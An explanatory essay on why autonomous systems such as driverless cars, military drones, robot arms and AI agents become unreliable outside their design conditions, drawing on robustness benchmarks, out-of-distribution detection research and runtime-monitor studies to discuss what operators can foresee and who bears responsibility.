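# Why autonomous systems are unreliable outside their design conditions, and what this means for operator responsibility

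## What are a system's design conditions, and who counts as its operator?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once somebody activates it, chooses and carries out actions for a time without further human input. Examples include driverless taxis, Mars rovers, some air-defence guns and AI agents (programs that work through multi-step tasks on a computer). Developers build and test each system for certain tasks, surroundings and inputs, which together make up its design conditions. Even an excellent record within those conditions is a poor guide to how the system will behave outside them, where it may do something that the person who activated it never intended. Engineers want to know why this happens and whether anyone can catch it in time, while philosophers, courts and military lawyers want to know who is responsible for the result.

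### What makes a system autonomous

One of the more usable definitions of autonomy comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". If targets are replaced with actions in general, the definition also works for a car or a computer program, because it depends on who makes the choice and not on the hardware. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the definition functional rather than physical, and for that reason argues for extending it from drones to the software that commands them.

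A system's sophistication is irrelevant too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the basic mechanism in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) as a loop in which the machine takes in information through sensors, processes it with control software, and acts on the result. Some engineers call the simpler versions "automatic" or "automated" and keep "autonomous" for systems that also analyse their own situation. The ICRC found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems and treats them as one class.

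A system's autonomy also depends on what its user allows it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly fly a whole mission and find its target unaided. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that a human still had to make the final decision to attack or abort. The same drone would become an autonomous weapon if its user dropped that step. The user therefore partly decides how autonomous the system is, and can be asked to justify that decision.

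### Developer, operator, supervisor, bystander

The developer is the person or organisation that designs, trains and tests a system and states what it is for. The operator decides to use the system at a given place and time. A supervisor watches it, on site or remotely, and is expected to step in when needed. A bystander is anyone the system can affect who had no part in the decision to use it, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.

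Military usage is narrower. The Pentagon's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which excludes the commander who orders its use. The Department of Defense still asks for "appropriate care" from those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon, as well as from those who operate it. The broader sense works better for questions of blame, because whoever decides to use a system in a particular situation is the one who matches it, or fails to match it, to its surroundings.

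One person can hold several of these roles. A motorist who switches on an automated motorway feature is its operator and, if the car may hand back control, also its supervisor. A robotaxi company may write the software, own the cars and employ the people who watch them from a control room. The division between developer and operator still matters because they control the system at different times. The ICRC borrows two terms for this from a panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, "control by design" for control during development and "control in use" for control at activation and during operation. A developer can restrict what a system is able to do anywhere, but the operator usually has to decide whether it should run on a particular road on a particular night.

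### How the car industry writes design conditions down

Carmakers and their regulators formally state a driving system's design conditions as its operational design domain. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system or one of its features. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

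Shakeri (2024), an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that SAE never defines "operating condition" or relates the design domain to the world outside it. Shakeri therefore starts with the operational domain, meaning all the terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic in which vehicles move. The operational *design* domain is the part of it where one particular system is designed to drive safely. Only a car at SAE's Level 5, which needs no driver anywhere, would have a design domain as large as the operational domain.

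Shakeri's example is an automated car that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Written formally, the specification is a set of statements about attributes:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each attribute has a value at a time *t* and a position (*x*, *y*), so each statement is true or false at that time and position. The car is inside its design domain when all three statements are true. If a car ahead breaks down and its driver walks along the hard shoulder, the second statement becomes false, and the automated car is outside its design domain even though it is still in its lane.

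Shakeri deliberately kept the example short, and a working specification would be far longer. None of the three statements covers snow, so a car could satisfy them all in a blizzard. Even a longer specification covers only the attributes that somebody thought to list, which is why standards bodies publish checklists of them. One British checklist, PAS 1883, sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (chiefly other traffic). The specification also needs updating. A design domain is specific to one system, and Shakeri points out that it changes whenever the sensors do. Roads change too, and new kinds of vehicle appear on them.

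A single car may have several design domains. *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes an automatic parking feature that can run without a standby driver, but only within the mapped boundary of one campus. Other features in the same car may have different domains and levels of automation, so a claim that the car drives itself is incomplete unless it specifies which feature is meant and where it is used.

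Nothing guarantees that a car will meet only the conditions its engineers designed for. In the usual remedy, as Fraunhofer describes it, the system continuously compares actual conditions with the specification and treats a mismatch as an exit from the domain. It then starts a fallback, which is what a system does when it can no longer do its task safely. In this case, the car drives to a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions. Fraunhofer notes that this requires the system to detect the exit reliably.

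### Why a failure rate needs its conditions

Reliability, in the ICRC's usage, is a measure of how often a system fails. People tend to speak of it as a property of the machine, like its weight. The ICRC rejects that view: reliability depends also on the environment, on how the system interacts with it, and on how complex the task is. Simple arithmetic bears this out. Let *r*<sub>c</sub> be a car's failure rate in condition *c*, and *p*<sub>c</sub> the share of its driving done in that condition. Its overall failure rate is the weighted sum

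*r* = Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> *r*<sub>c</sub>

Take some invented figures. A car fails once in 100,000 km on dry roads and once in 1,000 km on snow. A fleet that does 1% of its driving on snow will record about one failure per 50,000 km. Send the same fleet to a region where 30% of the driving is on snow, and it will fail about once per 3,300 km, though nobody has touched the software. The first figure was accurate, and it would have badly misled a buyer in the second region. If the test cars never met snow at all, there is no value of *r*<sub>c</sub> for snow, and nobody can work out the sum. (Researchers call such a difference between the situations of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift.)

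A system that rarely fails can still be unpredictable on a particular occasion. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine that explodes whenever a certain weight presses on it. The mine is highly reliable and its mechanism is well understood, but the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC concludes that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable in this broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place that the user does not know.

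A system can also fail without a broken part. The Department of Defense counts any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed" as a failure, and the causes it lists include coding errors, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a system that performs exactly as its developers designed it still fails if it does not perform as its operator intended.

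### Three limits

The first limit on a system is the set of tasks its developers built it for. Most autonomous weapons in service when the ICRC reviewed them in 2019 had narrow tasks, chiefly shooting down missiles, rockets and mortar rounds aimed at ships or bases. A gun designed only to recognise incoming rockets by their signatures cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The US Department of Defense commits itself to giving its AI capabilities "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing them within those uses. It also requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's missions, environments or targets differ substantially from those already approved.

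Limited understanding is a separate problem, and it can arise even when a system is doing the task its developer built it for. Some loitering weapons circle over an area until they detect a certain type of radar signal, then dive on its source. The person who launches one wants to disable an enemy's air defences, but the weapon responds to the signal and takes no account of whether civilians live beside the radar. In 2019 the ICRC made a similar point about image-recognition software, saying that it has no grasp of meaning or context and so makes mistakes that a human never would. The large AI models of 2026 handle context far better and can often plausibly explain why somebody wants a task done. But they still work from their instructions and inputs, which may not include the operator's reasons.

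The remaining limit is that systems depend on conditions where they act, such as light, terrain, signals and other people. For automated cars, *Edge conditions and crash-avoidance roles* (Ryerson, Miller and Winston, 2019) names bad weather, unmarked roads and routes shared with other kinds of traffic as conditions that a design domain may have to exclude. It uses the engineers' term "edge conditions" for situations that the technology cannot handle accurately. The weak point of most drones is the radio link to a human pilot. According to CSIS, electronic jamming, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut this link, after which most of these drones crash or drift off course. An operator can check some of these conditions beforehand, but others, especially other people's behaviour, may change after the system has started.

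### An instruction and the intent behind it

The operator's intent is the purpose behind an instruction, including the limits that the operator takes for granted and does not state. Suppose somebody going on holiday asks a neighbour to water the vegetable garden every evening, and it then rains hard for a week. The neighbour rightly doesn't water it, because the purpose was to keep the plants alive and nobody needed to add "unless it has rained". An irrigation system on a timer, set to the same schedule, waters the garden every evening as instructed and rots the seedlings.

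Some of those limits can be written down. The Department of Defense requires that autonomous weapons complete their attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and that they otherwise break off or obtain further input from the operator. But an order can stop fitting the situation while the weapon is still within those limits. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The formation named in the order no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one within its assigned search area.

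### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When such a case ends badly, people who ask who is responsible may be asking about responsibility, accountability or liability. Responsibility, in the strict sense, is being open to praise or blame. Accountability is being obliged to explain an outcome and answer for it. Liability is being legally bound to pay or be punished.

Legal liability, accountability and blame can fall on different people. Suppose a delivery robot skids on ice and injures a cyclist. Under some laws, the company that runs it owes damages even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Its safety manager may have to explain the accident to a regulator. Blame, if there is any, may belong to a dispatcher who saw the ice warning and sent the robot out anyway. If nobody deserves blame, philosophers call the situation a responsibility gap, and "meaningful human control" is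 one proposed way to prevent it. Official texts often don't distinguish these kinds of responsibility. Under the Department of Defense's principles for AI, its personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use" of these systems, which covers both developers and operators but doesn't divide responsibility between them.

### Where general-purpose AI fits

Design conditions are harder to specify for general-purpose AI systems. A carmaker can at least start by listing road type, speed and weather. A large language model accepts almost any text, and an agent built on one can act through whatever accounts and tools its user connects to it. Nobody lists the design conditions of such a system in full, so an operator has little basis for judging whether a task falls within them.

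Roles also blur when several companies are involved. One may train the model, a second may turn it into an agent, and an employee of a third may type the instruction. The third company is the operator because it decided to put the agent to work, but it may know the least about how the model was tested.

Military definitions have the same problem. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for the use of agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds that this does not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. CSIS would count any software agent as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets by itself. Both wrote after a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year. A broader definition would bring more agents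 under the directive's rules on testing and approval, but the testers would still have to decide which conditions to test them in.

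## Why does a system that passes its tests fail when conditions change?

To test a system that learns from data, developers usually collect many examples, such as camera images paired with the correct steering angles, and set some aside at random. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its errors on the remaining examples are small. The developers then run the trained model on the examples they set aside and count how often it is right.

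A good score on held-back examples is evidence that a model has done more than memorise its training data, but those examples came from the same pool as that data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the score to a contract that covers average performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning data in which each kind of situation occurs about as often as it did in training. The average can be high even if the model fails every time in a particular situation, provided that situation is rare in the pool. The contract no longer applies when the distribution shifts, for example because it snows, a technician fits a different camera or the operator starts a service in another city.

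### How far the error can rise

There is a mathematical ceiling on how much worse things can get. Let *P* be the distribution of situations in testing and *Q* the distribution in use, where a situation includes the right response to it. Score each outcome with a loss between 0 (correct) and 1 (complete failure), and write *R*<sub>P</sub> and *R*<sub>Q</sub> for the average loss under each distribution. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any one set of situations *A*:

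TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>A</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The ceiling is then

*R*<sub>Q</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>P</sub> + TV(*P*, *Q*)

Going from *P* to *Q* moves probability from some situations to others, and the share moved equals the distance between *P* and *Q*. In the worst case, the system is perfect in the situations that become rarer and fails completely in those that become more common. Since no loss exceeds 1, the average loss rises by at most the share moved.

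A hypothetical shuttle bus fails on 0.1% of trips inside its design conditions and on 20% of trips outside them. Its developer tested it only inside those conditions, but in service 2% of its trips fall outside them, perhaps because of fog.

| Conditions | Trips | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside design conditions | 98,000 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Outside design conditions | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
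| All | 100,000 | about 0.5% | 498 |

The shuttle fails five times as often as it did in testing, and 80% of the failures happen on the 2% of trips made in fog. The developer could reduce total failures by about 10% by halving the failure rate inside the design conditions, while the operator could reduce them by 40% by postponing half of the foggy trips to clear days.

Here the total variation distance is 0.02, so the ceiling is 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%. That bound is correct, if pessimistic, and an operator could plan around it. In practice such a bound seldom helps, because estimating the distance takes data from the new conditions, which nobody has before the system goes into service. For rich inputs such as images, the distance is also often close to 1. If a technician mounts a camera ten degrees off, hardly any image will match one from the old position, and the bound then allows a failure rate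 of 100%. The system might still work perfectly well if the change doesn't affect the features it relies on, but the bound doesn't take that into account.

### What a clean record proves

Testers often see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" and use it to set a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. A shuttle that completes 3,000 trips without a failure could still fail about once in every thousand trips.

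Even that modest conclusion holds only if the trials resemble use. If a company cancels its test runs in fog and then completes 3,000 trips without a failure, the resulting limit applies only to clear weather. Of 3,000 trips the invented shuttle makes in ordinary service, about 60 would be in fog, and about 12 of those would fail. The trials must also be of the same system, so, strictly speaking, a software update that changes the shuttle's behaviour restarts the count.

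Ordinary test trips are an impractical way to show that a system handles rare events safely. Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a fallen power line across the road, arises once in 10,000 trips. A programme of 3,000 test trips has a 74% chance of never encountering one. To show by the rule of three that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in a thousand such encounters, the company would need 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take some 30 million ordinary trips. Developers therefore stage rare events on test tracks or simulate them, and then have to argue that the staged or simulated events resemble real ones.

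### Cues that hold only in training

Training reinforces whatever gives the right answer on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks in the photographs. Surgeons had drawn the marks around lesions that doctors already judged cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer very well. A clinic using the model to help make that judgement would photograph the lesion before anyone had marked it, so the cue would be missing.

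In that case the best-scoring model has to use the misleading cue, because the ink carries information that the lesion's image may lack. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in a subtler problem they call underspecification. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. Similarly, a training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on held-back data. Some of these models may rely on the right features and others on accidental ones. Their test scores are the same, so the developer gets one kind or the other by chance.

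D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). The resulting models performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A mismatch between training and use cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained in otherwise identical ways should then have shown the same defects. The models date from 2020, but the reasoning does not depend on their size. An operator therefore cannot assume that a retrained version with the same test score will behave like the old one in unfamiliar conditions.

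### Robot arms and moved cameras

Simulated robots suit such stress tests, because an experimenter can change one thing in a scene and leave the rest alone. Many of these experiments build on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". The systems under test are mostly vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements of a robot arm. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of them under seven kinds of change. Three of the models had these success rates, in per cent:

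| Model | Unaltered | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Object layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The three score within 3 points of each other on the unaltered tasks, but 55 points apart when the camera is moved. Some of the camera changes were large, up to twice the original distance or a swing of tens of degrees, so these results are not evidence that a slight knock to the camera disables a robot. But a person steering the arm by video would probably still cope with most of these changes.

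Fei and colleagues then looked for the cues behind the high scores. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected several models, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success rates. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks when the experimenters left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup. As long as the soup stays in its usual place, a model that has only learned to go there does as well as one that has learned to find the soup, so the unaltered test cannot distinguish them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that some arms carried out the familiar grasp even after the experimenters had removed the object, though it does not treat this as proof of memorisation.

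Later models have closed some of these gaps. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that succeeds on 98.2% of unaltered tasks and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, the change that had reduced π<sub>0</sub> to 6.6%. The ΔWAM model's success rate drops to 60.9% when the camera is moved and to 58.4% with a new layout. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than 2 points each to changes in lighting, background and image noise, but moving the camera cuts its success rate to 9.8%.

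Extra training helps most with the changes it includes. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations in varied scenes. In tests with the camera moved, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with the arm in a new starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In a similar experiment on new tasks, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* raised average success under five kinds of change from 47.9% to 70.1%, but more than two-thirds of the gain came from one of them, obstacles in the arm's path. Under changes to the camera's calibration, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Such training is worthwhile, but it extends the design conditions to only some kinds of change and leaves other weaknesses in place.

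Combinations of changes are harder to prepare for than single changes because the number of combinations grows so quickly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested a model called π<sub>0.5</sub> under two changes that it handled 70.0% and 92.5% of the time separately. If the two caused failures independently, it should have handled both together about 65% of the time. It succeeded 12.5% of the time, and four other models scored between 9% and 13%. The benchmark has only eight test tasks, though, and one in eight is 12.5%, so the combination may have made seven tasks almost impossible for every model without making tasks in general so much harder. But Fei and colleagues found, in 2,000 trials for each pair of changes, that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than its results on the single changes implied. Testing a system separately in fog and in darkness therefore does not show that it can handle a foggy night.

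*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has the most practical result for a buyer comparing products. It tested six publicly released robot models on the standard LIBERO tasks, and their average scores differed by only 1.58 points. The gap grew to 14.62 points under altered conditions and 31.08 points under reworded instructions. GR00T-N1.7 beat π<sub>0.5</sub> on the standard tasks, by 97.9% to 96.5%, but when the robot's starting state changed, GR00T-N1.7 scored 38.4% and π<sub>0.5</sub> scored 75.1%. The six models differ in design as well as training, so this is not underspecification in the strict sense of D'Amour and colleagues, but the buyer has the same problem, because the published score doesn't show which model will fail when conditions change.

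### Known unknowns

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose how conditions change. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), studied changes that are unplanned or caused by an enemy. According to Holland Michel, an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. Battlefield conditions threaten all four of these qualities. For example, smoke can hide half a scene and leave the data incomplete.

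Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the other ways data can go wrong. A camera trained in desert glare may misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, which is a failure of alignment. An enemy may feed a scouting robot false location data so that it marks the wrong street as safe. Deception can take very little effort. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In another experiment, a paper label with the word "iPod" made an object-recognition program classify an apple as an iPod.

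Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", and calls them known unknowns. An operator can know that some failure will come without knowing which. In an example from Popular Science, if testing reveals that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no such cluster appeared in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. The error can also spread, as in Holland Michel's example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians, after which soldiers with no time to check act on its assessment.

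Testing can make some kinds of failure foreseeable. The robot experiments exposed classes of weakness, such as dependence on the camera's position, and a developer who has read about them can expect trouble if the camera moves, without knowing exactly what the arm will do. In its announcement of the report, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for these classes of failure, but it better describes particular failures, and combinations and deceptions that nobody has tried. How much an operator could have foreseen therefore depends partly on how much testing was done and whether the operator saw the results.

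### Do larger and more general models cope better?

One objection is that most of this evidence comes from fairly small, specialised models. A system trained on a large part of the internet has had many varied examples of fog, radiators and tomato sauce, so far fewer situations should be new to it.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a robot model that had only the standard LIBERO training but still performed well when the wording, lighting, background and layout changed. The paper credits the strong general vision-language model underlying the robot model. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* disputes that explanation and attributes the difference in robustness to how a developer connects the general model to the part that controls the arm. Under both explanations, a robot can contain a capable general model and still fail to benefit from what that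 model has learned.

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised and general models on a simulated two-armed robot. The researchers trained seven robot models on 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks. The best on average, π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded 68.7% of the time on familiar tasks, 48.1% with new examples of familiar kinds of object, and 18.6% with kinds of object missing from the demonstrations. They also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the same robot without training it on the benchmark. It succeeded 41.2% of the time on familiar tasks, 43.9% with new examples, and 52.4% with new kinds of object.

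So the shift that badly hurt the specialist's performance did not hurt the general model's. (The rise to 52.4% probably does not mean that novelty helps it, since the groups contain different tasks and it was much better at some than others.) But the general model was far behind π<sub>0.5</sub> on familiar work, with only 26.5% success at passing objects from one hand to the other and 13.1% at tasks with moving parts such as drawers. It also took about 13 times as long as the robot's movements themselves, too slow for real-time control. A factory would still do better with the specialist as long as it handles the same parts.

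Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would help the specialist. They added demonstrations from 736 further tasks for a one-armed robot, kept the amount of computation fixed, and found no consistent improvement. The general model's advantage seems to come from broad knowledge of what objects are and what words refer to, and a few thousand more demonstrations of grasping do not supply that knowledge.

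But broad knowledge does not guarantee consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, written in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 language models answered every question several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it consistently answered all four variants correctly across repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

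The questions are easy, but the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so the scores probably understate how well these systems do on everyday requests. This selection does not explain the inconsistency, though, because the best models could solve nearly every family of questions but did not do so every time. Small error rates also add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

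These failures are harder for an operator to anticipate than failures in snow. A picture of coffee mugs does not look like the edge of a system's design conditions, and a variant of a question the model has just answered correctly looks even safer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text. Cars, drones and robot arms all depend on vision, and often have no extra time to reason.

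## Why does the system often not notice that it has left its design conditions?

An operator who cannot predict a failure could still limit the damage if the system detected unfamiliar conditions and stopped. A monitor can detect such conditions in four main ways. It can check the situation against a list of permitted conditions, measure how unusual each input is, track the model's confidence or internal activity, or compare one sensor's readings with another's. All four methods miss some unfamiliar conditions and raise some false alarms.

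Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three monitors on one task, locating the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle lay within a permitted approach cone. Another compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with their usual range in the training images. The last looked for abnormal activity inside the neural network that located the runway. The researchers also ran the two image-based monitors on pictures with artificial fog, blur or noise. These are some of the results, as percentages of all images:

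| Monitor | Original images: errors caught | Original images: correct results rejected | Dense fog: errors caught | Dense fog: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.9 | – | – |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Network activity | 4.0 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | – | – |

The network made errors on 20.2% of the original images and 29.3% of those in dense fog. On the original images, the three monitors together caught just under half the errors. They also rejected many images in which the network had located the runway correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all images.

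### Checking a list of permitted conditions

The position check could not have detected the fog, because fog does not change an aircraft's coordinates. The written design conditions required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset contained no weather records, so the monitor could not check that requirement.

Even when a sensor covers a condition, the monitor depends on the sensor being right. In Shakeri's formal scheme, two interpretations can give the same attribute different values at the same place and time. If a car's design domain excludes pedestrians and its camera misses one, the car's interpretation sets "pedestrian present" to false, and the monitor reports that the car is inside its design domain.

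Fog may blind the same camera that the system needs to detect it. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The feature has a "degradation detection system" that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. By March 2026 the count had reached nine, and NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles. The regulator is concerned that both the original detection system and a later update fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver appropriately (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2026). CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not yet found a defect.

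A car may still be in danger even if it quickly detects that conditions have changed. Fraunhofer gives the example of German drivers, who learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain starts, a gap that was safe a moment earlier may be too short, and the car needs time to widen it. Until the gap is wide enough, the car has to rely on the driver ahead not braking hard.

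A list of design conditions also cannot reveal gaps in what the model learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, points out that a trained model only approximates its design domain. For example, a rare traffic sign may be within the permitted conditions but appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The car then misreads the sign even though it meets every condition on the list.

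### Measuring how unusual an input is

Researchers call the second approach out-of-distribution detection. In the runway test, the image-properties monitor rejected about 95% of the images with dense fog. But it rejected correct results at nearly the same rate as errors, so it had detected the fog but not which images the network would get wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator wants. If the aircraft should not land by camera in fog, the monitor is right to reject every image.

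The monitor did not detect subtler changes. A medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass almost doubled the network's errors, to 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as it rejected of the original images. The blur ruined details that the network needed but hardly affected the four properties that the monitor measured.

More elaborate detectors measure distance in the network's features, the internal quantities it computes from an image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a network learns only the features that help it separate its training classes. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for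 the two largely overlapped. The detector's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input looks more unusual to it than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A system can leave its design conditions without any change in its input. Suppose a green label in a warehouse has always marked an empty pallet, and a new supplier uses green for lithium batteries. The robot's camera records the same picture it has recorded thousands of times before. Measuring how unusual the picture is cannot reveal the problem, because only the label's meaning has changed.

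### Watching the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence level with each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers usually check this on held-back test data, so the check, like the test score, only covers conditions similar to those in that data. A model that is perfectly calibrated in clear weather may still give answers with 90% confidence in fog when only 60% of them are right.

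The usual formula for confidence makes this worse. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs computes a raw score *z* for each and converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*P*(cat) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*z*<sub>cat</sub> − *z*<sub>dog</sub>)</sup>)

The classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give 99.8% confidence in "cat", and so do scores of −2 and −8, although both are low. The classifier has no way to answer "neither". It may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

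Some detectors therefore use the raw scores directly. Li and colleagues tested several detectors of both types on 14 image models, setting each threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed. Results were worse for a language model that judged the logical relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy, where over 92% of the examples from two other datasets passed as familiar. The detectors also made the opposite mistake with photographs showing several objects. These were common in training but produced low confidence because more than one label was correct.

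Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose, rather than whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Using more data and larger models improved detection only slowly. Adding an "anything else" class worked if its examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but not hamsters and mice.

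For a car, a missed object is more dangerous than a mislabelled one. *TRIM* (2026) notes that a detector that overlooks an object may produce no candidate detection, and so no low confidence score to signal the error. Monitoring the network's internal activity avoids that problem but still relies on the failing network. In the runway test with the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images, and the activity monitor caught only about 6% of those errors.

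### What theory allows

It would be useful to know whether a better detector could remove these weaknesses. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper of 2022, studied this mathematically. In their model, a learner receives *n* examples from the familiar distribution *D*<sub>in</sub> only. In use, inputs come from a mixture

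*D* = (1 − π) *D*<sub>in</sub> + π *D*<sub>out</sub>

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. The learner has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as *n* grows, at a guaranteed rate, for every mixture in the family under study.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible mixtures. One obstacle is overlap. If the same input can be familiar or unfamiliar, as with the green label, training examples cannot show which it is. They also proved that the task can be impossible without overlap, because the same training data fit many different boundaries. Suppose a developer has tested a shuttle bus at 2, 9, 15 and 21 °C. Most people would accept 12 °C as familiar because they assume that the effects of temperature change gradually. That assumption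 doesn't come from the four readings, and the equivalent assumption for an image with millions of pixels is much harder to state.

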